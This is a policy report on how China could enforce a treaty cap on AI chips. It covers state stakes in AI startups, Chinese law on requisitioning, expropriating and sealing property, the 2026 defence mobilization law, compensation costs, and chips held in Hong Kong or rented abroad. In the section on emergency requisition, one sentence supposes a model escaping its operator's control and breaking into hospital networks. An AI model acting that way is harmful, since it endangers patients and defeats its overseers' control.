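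These percentages measure a claim on profits. At a Moonshot shareholders' meeting, each fund's manager would normally cast its vote, and the eighteen bodies may never have discussed Moonshot with one another. The directors named in the company's July reorganisation were Yang and two other members of its management, according to National Business Daily's *月之暗面资本化进程提速* (2026). Nothing suggests that the pension fund could get any accelerators switched off.

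Look-through figures can also misidentify the owner. WireScreen attributes 1.7 percent of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0 percent to Xu Chenye, both founders of Tencent, and treats these stakes as personal. Together, the stakes almost exactly match what Tencent's vehicles bought in the June round. More likely, the two men hold those vehicles as nominees for Tencent, and WireScreen traced ownership past the company to them. A chip register that used the same method could assign a platform's hardware to its founders.

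WireScreen compares DeepSeek and Moonshot with three other independent developers of large models, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu. The table uses WireScreen's August figures except for DeepSeek's, which include the second round.

| Company | Founder's position | Government stake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 67.4%, with nearly all the votes | About 0.23% with votes; about 4.7% in state money without them |
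| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1%, all through funds and partnerships |
| StepFun | New register pending | Shanghai state investors; percentages pending |
| MiniMax | 22.7% of shares, with control through extra votes | No figure given |
| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

The percentages for DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun describe mainland operating companies. Many Chinese startups also had a parent in the Cayman Islands that took foreign investors' money and filed nothing in China, so the mainland register didn't show all of their ownership. Some are now removing that parent. StepFun did so in April, and Moonshot is dissolving its Cayman holding company before a planned Hong Kong listing, according to *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf* (Seyfferth, November 2026). Of the five startups, WireScreen expects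 only MiniMax to keep a parent abroad.

DeepSeek's parent is a mainland company based in Hangzhou, which makes officials' work somewhat easier. An order to the parent would bind the top of the group, and its shareholder register would name all its direct owners. Officials would still have to establish which company in the group holds the chips. A subsidiary could own the data centre that DeepSeek is reportedly building in Inner Mongolia, while the national fund's vote is in the parent.

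### Tencent's stakes in its rivals

Tencent has invested in all five startups while developing its own models. At DeepSeek, it owns more than 33 percent of the first investors' partnership, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), and about 9.6 percent of the second. Tencent paid 20 billion yuan for these holdings, which come to roughly 4 percent of DeepSeek after dilution, and has no vote there. It is also a registered shareholder of Moonshot through an investment vehicle. Reports of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36 percent, and neither company has confirmed any of these figures.

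If a register assigned chips to the group that controls them, all of DeepSeek's hardware would count as Liang's and none of it as Tencent's. Moonshot would be a harder case if Alibaba held 36 percent, although Yang would still have the majority. A rule based on ownership alone would split each startup's chips among a dozen investors.

Platforms may have more influence as suppliers than as shareholders. The legal scholar Angela Zhang notes in The Wire China that Alibaba has reportedly invested in several AI startups. She adds that some such investments came partly as cloud credits, which tie the startup to the investor's data centres. Officials who wanted to reduce such a startup's computing could go to Alibaba's cloud business without involving the startup's shareholders.

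State-owned telecom companies could play the same role. China Mobile has invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot and runs a large cloud business. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reports that when China Mobile became a Moonshot shareholder, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences suggested the partnership could give the startup more stable computing resources. If a startup came to depend on China Mobile's machines, the state could easily limit it by telling China Mobile to supply less.

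### What a shareholding adds to a regulator's powers

Shares could still give the state information. Ivan Platonov, a technology analyst in Beijing, told Nikkei Asia that new technology companies are "a black box" to the Chinese state and that regulators would want supervision inside them. A director who votes on investment plans every quarter would see a chip budget before the company placed its orders, and could compare what the company spent with what it declared to a register.

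Investors can put a large sum into an AI startup and still learn little about it. Participants in DeepSeek's second round received few documents about the company, and those who asked for better terms were mostly told there was nothing to negotiate, according to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026). One state investor stayed out because its own rules did not let it invest through the round's structure. The national fund may know more because, as a direct shareholder in a limited liability company, it can ask under Chinese company law to inspect the accounts, which should include chip purchases.

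Jeffrey Towson, a former Peking University professor, took the opposite view, saying the ByteDance stake changed little because the state can intervene in Chinese media companies and control them without owning any part of them. Later events support him. Regulators have opened a data-security probe into DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to reporting by The Information cited in Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Officials could investigate both companies, although the state had only a tiny voting stake in DeepSeek and no direct holding in Moonshot. They had not needed shares to station investigators inside Didi either.

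Beijing therefore hardly needs shares in a company to force a cut. A regulator can order whichever company owns the chips to comply, without having to win a vote. A well-placed director would give Beijing some early warning, especially about purchases that need no import approval, such as Huawei's chips.

### Limiting a company the state partly owns

State investment could even weaken a cap. Zhang argues in The Wire China that a government with a stake in an AI lab has a conflict of interest and may hesitate to act against the company on safety or competition grounds. She was writing about proposals for the US government to buy into American labs, but the argument applies to China too. Moonshot's last private round valued it at about $50 billion. If the government bodies' 18.1 percent stake applied to the whole group, it would be worth about $9 billion, including $3.7 billion for the pension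 fund. A cap that cut Moonshot's value by a fifth would cost the pension fund about $740 million on paper. Later fundraising has probably diluted these stakes, so the real sums may be smaller.

The golden shares don't raise this problem, because the CAC's fund and its partners have 2 million yuan invested in ByteDance's subsidiary, and losing it would hardly affect them.

The national AI fund's goals would conflict with a cap, which may matter more than the money it invests. Zhang traces the fund's initial 60 billion yuan to the third phase of China's state semiconductor fund, which exists to reduce reliance on foreign chip suppliers. She sees the DeepSeek investment as a way to make DeepSeek's models run well on domestic chips, so that more developers buy those chips. The only outside vote at DeepSeek therefore belongs to an institution that wants the company to use more Chinese accelerators.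 Under a cap, officials would have to tell the fund to support using fewer.

Xi could give such an instruction, and a pension fund's losses would not stop a leadership that had decided to sign a treaty. Trouble would more likely come afterwards, when officials set quotas. Shenzhen's finance bureau and the city of Yangzhou have money in Moonshot, and Shanghai's state investors have money in StepFun. Each would have a reason to lobby for its own company and to ignore a few machines running above that company's limit. Beijing could reduce the risk by keeping local governments out of inspections, but it would then need far more inspectors of its own.

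## The law on requisitioning, expropriating and freezing chips

Regulators can achieve a lot by summoning executives, but a treaty cap would have to last for years, and companies, lenders and foreign governments would want to know its legal basis. Chinese law lets the state take property in two ways. Under requisition (*zhengyong*), the state uses property temporarily, then returns it or compensates the owner. Under expropriation (*zhengshou*), the state takes ownership permanently and pays for it. A third possibility is freezing, which here means an order that leaves chips with their owner but forbids the owner to use, move or sell them.

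Article 13 of the Constitution allows the state to expropriate or requisition citizens' private property in the public interest, in accordance with law and with compensation. The Civil Code requires "fair and reasonable" compensation and covers movable property, such as servers, as well as land and buildings. Neither text gives a particular official the power to take machines out of a data centre, so that power has to come from another statute.

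Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves the expropriation and requisition of non-state property for statutes, which only the National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee can pass. Ministries therefore cannot authorise either on their own. The legislature can delegate this power to the State Council, China's cabinet, but normally for no more than five years. If the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) ordered ByteDance to hand over 10,000 H200 chips, citing only its own notice, ByteDance would have a good legal argument against the order, though it might not dare to use it.

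### Requisition in an emergency

Article 245 of the Civil Code allows requisition for urgent needs "such as disaster relief and epidemic control". Under the Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, governments from the county level upwards and their departments may requisition equipment, facilities, sites and vehicles to deal with an emergency. They must return the property promptly once they have finished with it or the emergency is over, and pay fair and reasonable compensation.

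An accelerator is plainly equipment, so the harder question is whether a treaty would count as an emergency. The law defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society, and it lists natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social security incidents (such as riots and terrorist attacks). A treaty negotiated over months would not be a sudden event.

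An AI accident might count as an emergency. If a model escaped its operator's control and started breaking into hospital networks, officials could reasonably call this an accident or a security incident. They might not need to requisition anything, because the same law lets them prohibit or restrict the use of equipment during the response. They could have the operator's data centres switched off the same day. But this power would end with the emergency, and it would be hard to apply to companies whose models were not involved.

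### Requisition under the 2026 mobilization law

The National Defense Mobilization Law governs how China turns civilian resources to military use. The Standing Committee revised it on 28 August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. 党建网, a Communist Party website, published the Chinese text as *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). Under Article 13, the Standing Committee can decide on general or partial mobilization if there is a threat to China's "sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security and development interests". The State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, propose it, and the president issues the order.

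If the threat is direct and demands an immediate response, the State Council and the commission may use a faster route, taking the necessary measures first and reporting to the Standing Committee at the same time. Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site, reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, argues that the revised wording probably lets Beijing use the law short of war. This is a fair reading, since the text nowhere requires a war. But the change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2010 law already contained the exception for direct threats.

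The phrase "development interests" is new to this law. The original version, *中华人民共和国国防动员法* (2010), listed only sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity and security. But the phrase was already in Article 47 of the National Defense Law, a broader statute on the armed forces and defence policy (China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*, 2020).

Beijing could probably justify mobilizing to keep a treaty. Advocates of a cap believe superintelligence threatens everyone's survival, which would make it a threat to China's security. Article 3 also requires mobilization work to follow Xi's "holistic" view of national security, which extends far beyond military matters. If the Standing Committee declared that uncontrolled AI development threatened the country, no Chinese court would overrule it.

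The definition in Article 2 counts against using the law this way. It defines mobilization as measures that ensure a rapid switch between peace and war and turn economic and social strength "into national defence strength". Switching off a fifth of ByteDance's chips would not strengthen China's defences in any ordinary sense. Article 19 also requires the state to lift mobilization measures once the threat has gone, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to last until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades.

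The requisition rules fit a cap even less well. Article 63, as 聯合新聞網 reports it, lets governments from the county level upwards take civilian resources once the state has decided to mobilize and its reserves cannot meet the need in time. Under the April draft of the bill (NPC Observer, *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision*, 2026), army, police or militia units state what they need. The local government then organises the requisition, registers the property and gives the owner a receipt. After use, it must return the property in working order and pay for direct economic losses.

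All of this assumes that the state wants to use what it takes. If the army requisitioned 10,000 H200s under these rules, it would presumably run them, leaving the country's computing power unchanged. The chips would also move from a company that foreign inspectors might be able to visit to a military site that they almost certainly could not. An American government watching for cheating would find that more alarming than leaving the chips with ByteDance.

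Mobilizing would also do serious diplomatic damage, because Beijing could hardly invoke the mobilization law to carry out an arms control agreement without frightening its neighbours. Analysts in Defense News' *China changes law to mobilize all resources in case of conflict* (2026) took the law's revision alone as a possible sign of preparation for a conflict over Taiwan or in the South China Sea. One of them, the Australian scholar Carl Thayer, said that in a war China would have "immediate unfettered access" to civilian resources. Given the law's conditions, that is an exaggeration on paper, though perhaps not in practice.

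The special measures in Article 73 come closer to a freeze. After a decision to mobilize, the state may impose controls on listed industries, including telecommunications and information networks, and the April draft also allows "other special measures" as needed. Under the draft, the State Council and the Central Military Commission decide on these controls, apply them only where mobilization is in force and must end them when they are no longer necessary. After mobilizing, the government could use this article to stop data centres from training large models.

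### Surveys, data and the duty to serve

Article 26 of the mobilization law applies in peacetime and would be useful for a cap. It makes surveys of "mobilization potential", meaning the civilian capacity available for defence, part of the government's regular statistics. The state draws up a list of things to survey and keeps the results up to date. Organisations that receive a survey must answer truthfully, accurately, completely and on time. This duty is new, according to Xu Kui, a professor at the army's National Defence University interviewed in 中国军网's *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (2026).

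In the same interview Li Weihai, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said that mobilization now extends to fields such as data support and the scheduling of computing power. If officials see computing power as something to mobilize, they could easily add accelerators to the survey. Newspim's *中 국방동원법 전면 개정* (2026), a South Korean report that cites Hong Kong's Ming Pao, describes a new NDRC department that handles the daily work of the national mobilization commission. The NDRC also approves H200 purchases, so the ministry making those decisions might receive figures on the chips companies already have.

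Chinese law limits how officials could use these figures for a cap. The Statistics Law forbids them to use survey answers that identify a particular respondent for anything except statistics, so a company could object if its quota came straight from its survey form. Article 11 of the mobilization law also bars anyone from leaking state secrets and trade secrets learned through mobilization work, so officials could not give the results to an international inspection body. The survey would work better as a private check on the declarations that companies made under a separate treaty law. The penalties also look weak. Under the April draft, the government must first order a company that refuses to answer or lies to correct its answer by a deadline. Only then can it force the company to comply and fine it, and the draft doesn't specify the size of the fine.

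The revised law also covers data and software, mostly to support military production. Companies that take on such work must stock the data, software, materials and equipment it requires. After a decision to mobilize, their suppliers of these things must serve them first. The state compensates companies for direct losses from military production tasks, but Article 49 does not clearly cover a supplier's losses from putting its other customers second.

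Article 7 allows the state, in accordance with law, to collect and use data "closely related" to mobilization. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a briefing by a company that sells intelligence on Chinese firms, concludes that no legal barrier now separates a Chinese company's data from the army's needs. This goes further than the article, which still leaves the conditions of collection to other laws. Article 8 promotes "emerging fields" without naming any. Xu counted AI among them, but Datenna is wrong that the article does so explicitly.

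Article 60 lists the organisations that must perform defence service, meaning support for military operations, civil protection and public order. The list includes organisations in transport, telecommunications, cybersecurity, energy, news media and defence research, but does not name cloud or AI companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably fall under telecommunications because of their cloud businesses, and ByteDance might also fall under news media because of its news app. A startup such as Moonshot, which builds models and may rent its chips, has a stronger case for being outside the list.

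Hoffman takes a broader view in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* (2026), arguing that AI developers are directly accountable to wartime planning and that the law treats a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as something the state can mobilize. She may be right about Beijing's intentions, but the list of sectors has little bearing on who could lose chips. It obliges organisations to supply trained teams and services, while the April draft's requisition chapter covers equipment that belongs to any organisation or individual. Being outside the listed sectors would not protect a startup from requisition.

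That chapter fits hardware much better than software. The draft defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, sites and "other materials" that people own or use for production, services and daily life. A rack of H200s clearly qualifies. The definition was not written for files such as a trained model's weights, which the state could copy without depriving the owner of anything.

### Whether expropriation is a new power

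The revision attracted attention in Taiwan and the West mainly because it added "expropriation" to the title of the chapter on civilian resources, which used to cover requisition, as 联合早报 notes. Domino Theory, citing the Institute for the Study of War, presents this as an increase in Beijing's power to seize private property. 聯合新聞網 attributes the alarm to the common understanding that the state will not return expropriated property.

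The Constitution has allowed expropriation of private property in general terms since 2004. Article 51 of the National Defense Law, in the version that took effect in January 2021, allows the state to "expropriate or requisition" the equipment, vehicles, premises and other property of organisations and individuals to meet mobilization needs, and requires fair and reasonable compensation for direct economic losses. China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense (2020)* (2020) is an English version.

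The 2026 revision of the mobilization law specifies which governments may expropriate property and when, which Article 51 does not. Article 63 of the revised law gives the power to governments at county level and above, once the state has mobilized and its reserves have run short. The April draft mentioned only requisition, so the drafters added expropriation in the four months before the final vote. The change may have been meant only to bring the two laws into line, but it still makes it easier for local officials to expropriate property.

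Both laws tie the expropriation of equipment to mobilization. Outside mobilization, the Civil Code specifically authorizes the expropriation of land, houses and other immovable property, but it has no matching provision for movable property. Beijing appears to have no general statute under which it could expropriate a company's accelerators in peacetime, though it could offer to buy them without any special power.

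The law on expropriating housing shows how the state could fill the gap. Under *国有土地上房屋征收与补偿条例* (2011), the State Council's regulation on expropriating buildings on state-owned land, city and county governments decide on each expropriation and owners receive fair compensation. The first ground the regulation lists is the needs of "national defence and diplomacy", so Chinese law already accepts diplomacy as a public interest that can justify taking someone's home. A statute, the Urban Real Estate Administration Law, directed the State Council to write the regulation. The Standing Committee could likewise pass a short article authorising the expropriation of chips to carry out an arms control treaty and leaving the procedure and prices to the State Council.

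### Why existing law allows only a short freeze

A treaty cap would most naturally work by freezing, because the state wants the chips idle rather than for its own use. In Chinese administrative law, however, "freezing" applies to bank deposits and remittances. The equivalent for equipment is sealing, in which officials put an official seal on a closed facility or machine and the owner may not touch it.

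The Administrative Compulsion Law of 2011 lets an agency seal property for up to 30 days and, in complicated cases, extend the seal for up to another 30, unless another statute or a State Council regulation provides otherwise. The agency may seal only property connected with a suspected violation. It must then investigate and decide whether to confiscate the property, destroy it where the law requires that, or release it. The 60-day maximum is half the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for the first register.

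In theory the State Council could use the exception for regulations to allow longer seals on AI chips. This would be legally awkward, because the law treats sealing as a temporary measure during a case, and a company that bought its H100s lawfully has committed no violation. A ten-year seal would deprive the owner of the use of lawful property. Lawyers could fairly call that an expropriation, which requires a statute and compensation.

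A lasting freeze therefore calls for a statute. Its drafters could treat idle chips as property that the state had restricted in the public interest, and compensate the owners. Or they could make it an offence to hold chips above a quota after a certain date. The surplus chips would then be illegal property, which Chinese agencies can confiscate without compensation. The second version would be cheaper for the state and harsher on owners, and it would push companies to sell chips abroad or hide them before the date arrived. A government that chose it would be wise to offer a buyout first.

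Either way, the statute would have to define the chips it covered and the date for counting them, name an agency, and require regular review so that the freeze did not outlast the treaty. It would also have to let inspectors in. Foreign inspectors would raise particular problems under China's laws on state secrets and data, and the statute would need to specify which of those laws it overrode.

Ratifying a treaty would not by itself impose duties on companies, because China would first have to pass its own law. But the Standing Committee also ratifies treaties, so it could approve the treaty and the freeze at the same session.

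The Standing Committee could probably also act quickly. It took up the first draft of the mobilization revision on 27 April 2026 and adopted the final text 123 days later. For urgent matters it can pass a "decision", which is shorter than a full law and can take effect at once. On 24 February 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it used one to ban the eating of wild land animals, including those that farmers had bred legally for years. The ban took effect that day, and the committee told local governments to give affected farmers "certain compensation" according to circumstances. This is a close precedent for a chip freeze, because the state immediately ended a lawful private business for the sake of public safety and worked out the payments later. But the farmers had much less influence than Alibaba does.

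### Limits on use would need less

The Legislation Law's requirement for a statute applies to taking property, so Beijing could limit what owners do with their chips through a lower-level rule. Chinese law has no general doctrine that a severe restriction on use counts as expropriation. In the United States, owners can sometimes win compensation for such a restriction as a regulatory taking.

The State Council could require a permit for training runs above a given number of operations. The Administrative Licensing Law allows permits for activities that directly affect national or public security, and the State Council can create them by regulation. In an urgent case it can start with a decision and replace it with a regulation later. Permits would suit a training ceiling like the one in the draft treaty. They would also suit a cap on how many accelerators a company may run at once, provided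 the company could choose which ones to run and keep the rest as spares.

A ministry acting alone could do much less, because its rules may not reduce companies' rights or add to their duties without a basis in a statute or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. The State Council has also told ministries that fines they create in their own rules should generally not exceed 100,000 yuan, which is one-sixtieth of the current price of an eight-chip H200 server.

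If an agency withdraws a valid permit because the law or the circumstances have changed, the Administrative Licensing Law requires it to compensate the holder for property losses. A platform whose data centre had passed every approval could seek compensation by arguing that a cap had, in effect, withdrawn those approvals.

China has already shut down privately owned computing hardware on a similar basis. In May 2021 a State Council committee called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining, in which operators compete to solve numerical puzzles by computer for a reward. Within weeks provinces were closing mines, and Sichuan told its power companies to cut off power to 26 of them within two days. In September the NDRC and ten other bodies banned new mining projects and ordered existing ones to wind down. The state did not take the machines, and the September notice did not provide for compensation.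 Many owners sold their equipment or shipped it to Kazakhstan and the United States.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of bitcoin computing fell to zero that summer. By September it was back to about a fifth of the world total, because some miners had gone underground. This suggests that Beijing could act quickly against AI chips but might find it hard to verify compliance. A large AI data centre is harder to hide than a shed of mining machines, but mining had little support in government, whereas Beijing is subsidising AI.

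A limit on use would also leave the chips in place, so a company could obey for three years and then switch them all back on within hours if the treaty collapsed. Other governments would therefore rely more on inspectors than on Chinese law.

### What 10,000 H200s would cost

ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received 10,000 H200s, or 1,250 servers. If Beijing had the authority to take that many, buying them outright at the late-October 2026 mainland price of more than 6 million yuan a server would cost at least 7.5 billion yuan, or about $1.1 billion.

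Requisition for a year is harder to price, because Chinese statutes do not provide a formula. One approach is to charge the state rent. From January 2026, Amazon's cloud business charged $41.61 an hour in most regions for a server with eight H200s reserved in advance. At that rate, 1,250 servers would cost about $456 million a year, or 3.1 billion yuan. This is only a rough guide, because the price is American and includes electricity, buildings and Amazon's profit. Another approach is for the state to pay for wear, which would be a fifth of a server's value for each year of use if the server lasts five years.

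| Measure | Basis | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Requisition for one year | A fifth of the price a year earlier (about 2 million yuan a server) | 0.5 billion yuan |
| Requisition for one year | A fifth of the October 2026 price | 1.5 billion yuan |
| Requisition for one year | Amazon's rental price, January 2026 | 3.1 billion yuan |
| Outright purchase | Price a year earlier | 2.5 billion yuan |
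| Outright purchase | October 2026 price | 7.5 billion yuan |

The highest figure for a one-year requisition is about six times the lowest, and the amount an owner received would depend largely on the legal standard for compensation. The National Defense Law provides for compensation for "direct economic losses", which Chinese lawyers usually distinguish from expected profits. Under that standard, a platform that had to cancel its cloud customers' contracts would probably receive closer to 0.5 or 1.5 billion yuan than to 3.1 billion. The Emergency Response Law uses the looser standard of "fair and reasonable" compensation and omits the word "direct", so an owner could argue for rent.

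If the state bought the chips outright, the main dispute would be over the valuation date. The housing regulation requires at least the market price of similar property on the day the government announces the expropriation, and a rule for chips might copy it. But a chip that no one may switch on is worth very little inside China, so a valuation made one day after a cap was announced could wipe out most of the 7.5 billion yuan. An earlier date would protect owners but make the state pay a price that its own import controls had helped to triple.

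Compensating owners for retiring the 300,000 H100-equivalents above a ceiling of 1.5 million would cost 225 billion yuan, or about $33 billion. This estimate uses October's price for an H200 and counts each H200 as one H100. The state would presumably start with older chips, which would be cheaper. Beijing could afford the full sum, but the finance ministry would surely ask why it should pay companies to stop using chips when it could limit their use without paying.

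Some owners might get no compensation. The Constitution protects "lawful" private property, and customs officers can confiscate goods smuggled into China. But some of the chips that ChinaTalk counts as smuggled may be lawful property in China. A server that left Malaysia in breach of American export rules may have entered China with proper customs papers and the right duty paid. In that case, its owner has broken no Chinese law by holding it and would have the same claim to compensation as anyone else.

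### What owners could do about it

On paper, owners have reasonable remedies. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a company can sue, normally within six months, over a decision to requisition or expropriate its property, the amount of compensation, or an order sealing its equipment. A case against the NDRC or another ministry would start in an intermediate court. The company could first ask the ministry to reconsider and, if dissatisfied, either go to court or ask the State Council for a final ruling. The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, restates the rule that officials must follow legal limits and procedures when they take or seal a private company's property.

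The exceptions would matter more if the cap came from a treaty. Courts do not hear suits over acts of state in national defence and foreign affairs, or direct challenges to State Council regulations and other generally binding orders, so a company could not ask a judge to strike down the cap. It could sue over an order addressed to it, for example if officials had miscounted its chips, but the agency could reply that it was carrying out an international agreement. A suit does not normally suspend the order, so the chips would stay off while the case went on.

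In September, a reporter asked whether the mobilization law's expropriation clause could apply to Taiwanese companies on the mainland. A spokeswoman for the government's Taiwan Affairs Office answered that expropriation and requisition had clear legal conditions and procedures, 联合早报 reported, but she did not say that Taiwanese companies were exempt.

Foreign shareholders have some extra protection. Under the Foreign Investment Law, the state may expropriate foreign investments only in special circumstances, for the public interest, and with timely and fair compensation. China has also signed many investment treaties, some of which let investors take an expropriation dispute to international arbitration. Prosus, the Dutch group that is Tencent's largest shareholder, might consider such a claim. Arbitrators tend to give governments considerable freedom to regulate for public safety, and a cap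 that treated every company alike would be easier to defend than one that singled out Tencent.

In practice, owners would probably negotiate rather than sue. Alibaba did not contest its antitrust fine, and a platform that sued the NDRC over its chips would be suing the body that decides on its next chip order. It would do better to ask for a larger quota, later deadlines or priority for new Huawei hardware. Small cloud companies have less bargaining power and less to lose by suing, so the few court cases might come from them.

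Political discipline may protect owners better than courts when a local government oversteps. In February 2020 the city of Dali, in Yunnan province, used an officially stamped emergency requisition notice to take 598 boxes of face masks that were passing through on their way to Chongqing and other places short of them. After a public outcry, the city returned the masks it had not yet handed out, and higher authorities disciplined its leaders within weeks, without any court being involved. But those masks were bound for hospitals and attracted national sympathy, which a startup might not receive if a local government took its AI chips.

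Banks that had lent against the chips would probably join the companies in asking for a buyout. Under Article 390 of the Civil Code, a lender whose collateral the state expropriates has first claim on the compensation. If the state instead froze the chips without paying, the bank would be left with collateral it could neither sell nor run, and the borrower would lose the income meant to repay the loan.

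## Chips held in Hong Kong or rented abroad

Even a well-drafted mainland statute would miss many of the chips that Chinese AI companies use. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than half the amount held on the mainland, and Beijing has pushed some of their newest hardware into Hong Kong. A national cap would need a rule for which of these chips count towards China's total, and that rule could matter as much as the size of the cap.

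### Three ways to count the same company

A hypothetical platform based in Hangzhou owns 40,000 H100-equivalents in mainland data centres and 20,000 in rented space in Hong Kong, and rents another 30,000 from a company in Malaysia. Officials could count chips by where they are, who owns them or who uses them.

| Rule | Chips that count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Location, mainland only | Mainland | 40,000 |
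| Location, with Hong Kong | Mainland and Hong Kong | 60,000 |
| Legal owner | Mainland and Hong Kong | 60,000 |
| User | All three places | 90,000 |

Under a quota of 50,000 chips, the platform could buy 10,000 more if officials counted only its mainland chips, but it would have to give up 40,000 if they counted every chip it used.

The two totals of 60,000 match only by chance. If the company sold its Hong Kong chips to a leasing company and rented them back, its total by legal owner would fall to 40,000. Counting by user is the hardest method to evade this way and comes closest to measuring what the company could train. It is also the hardest to check, because the evidence is contracts and computer logs, many of them in other countries.

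### The H200s in Hong Kong

Last summer, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent bring about 10,000 H200s each into the mainland but wanted most of the rest of their American-licensed chips to stay outside, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong and use them there, according to a Reuters summary of the Financial Times' reporting in The Standard, *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026). Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs border, so chips there have not entered the mainland market that Beijing wants to reserve for Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

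Engineers in Beijing could use a Hong Kong cluster remotely, a practice TechRepublic describes as legal. They would send code and training data over a private line, start the run remotely and copy the finished model back. Sending text would take little time. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which would fill roughly 60 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second line could carry that in about 13 hours.

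Electricity is a much bigger problem. TechRepublic, citing Tom's Hardware, puts the city's installed data-centre capacity at about 581 megawatts, and existing customers presumably use much of that already. An H200 draws as much power as an H100, so at Epoch AI's figure of about 1,470 watts per installed chip, the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would need about 880 megawatts, one and a half times the city's capacity. The processors alone, at up to 700 watts each, would need up to 420 megawatts.

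ByteDance and Tencent also lack data centres in the city, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. This may mean only that they don't own any, since Tencent sells cloud services from Hong Kong, possibly from rented space. Even so, if each company had a licence for 100,000 chips and kept 90,000 of them in Hong Kong, the two would need about 265 megawatts there. The Hong Kong condition therefore limits how much computing power they can get from their licences, though nobody has set a figure.

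It is unclear who owns the chips in storage. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a republished Reuters report, does not name the owners. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to late October would account for at most 80,000 chips, so the company or its partners probably still hold most of the stockpile. If so, a count of Chinese-owned chips would leave most of it out. A count by location that included Hong Kong would add these unused chips to ChinaTalk's mainland figure, raising it from 1.8 million H100-equivalents to about 2.4 million.

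American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, while Beijing's import controls treat it as outside the mainland. American negotiators would surely object to a Chinese ceiling that left out a city where Beijing had told companies to put their best chips, so a treaty should name Hong Kong.

Beijing would then have to make the ceiling binding in Hong Kong, where mainland laws do not normally apply. Under the Basic Law, the city's constitutional document, the central government decides, after seeking the local government's views, whether a treaty extends to Hong Kong. The Standing Committee can also add a national law to the short list that applies in the city if the law concerns defence, foreign affairs or another matter outside Hong Kong's autonomy. It added the national security law in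 2020, within weeks of announcing the plan, and a law carrying out an arms control treaty would count as foreign affairs.

The gentler route is a local ordinance, but that could be slow. Hong Kong passed its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2003, six years after the treaty took effect. Owners would also have a better claim to payment in Hong Kong than on the mainland, because the Basic Law requires compensation for expropriated property to match its real value and to be paid in freely convertible currency without undue delay. It might be cheaper for Beijing to let the stored H200s go back to Nvidia.

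### What Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies turned to foreign data centres after Washington stopped them from buying the best chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips in the early 2020s, while demand in China fell. Data centre operators there could rent computing time to Chinese customers who could not lawfully import the chips.

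Nvidia's accounts are weak evidence for this story. The share of its revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 percent after the export controls began, according to a JPMorgan analysis summarized in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. But billing addresses don't reliably show where chips go, and the figures don't separate Chinese tenants from American cloud companies buying through Singapore.

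Chinese companies have also rented chips in the United States. The Information reported, before the current rules, that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from the American cloud company Oracle, which the export ban did not prevent as long as the chips stayed in the country. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, sought similar deals with other providers, and Alibaba and Tencent discussed getting chips for data centres they would run themselves in the United States. The report gives no quantities, and it is not clear whether any of these arrangements continue.

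Public estimates don't cover the hardware Moonshot owns, but the startup may also use chips abroad. NDTV Profit reports a Trump administration allegation that Moonshot used Nvidia chips in East Asia, and says it also sought access in Europe. The allegation includes no figures and comes from a government that wants tighter controls. But a cap on chips inside China would have little effect on a startup that rents most of its computing abroad, whatever its quota.

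ChinaTalk's figure of one million is therefore the only overall figure, and its split among companies is unknown. It may already be out of date. A week before Washington tightened its rules in November, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that companies were hurrying to sign up for foreign computing capacity while they could.

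### The American rule on remote access

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. It requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre to get an American licence if they know that the data centre will give Chinese companies a "significant" amount of computing power. The bureau decides each application individually. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule covers a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance.

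"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the size of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes this conversion from TechCrunch. Data centres that share work over a network count as one site, so a landlord can't get under the threshold by splitting a large cluster on paper.

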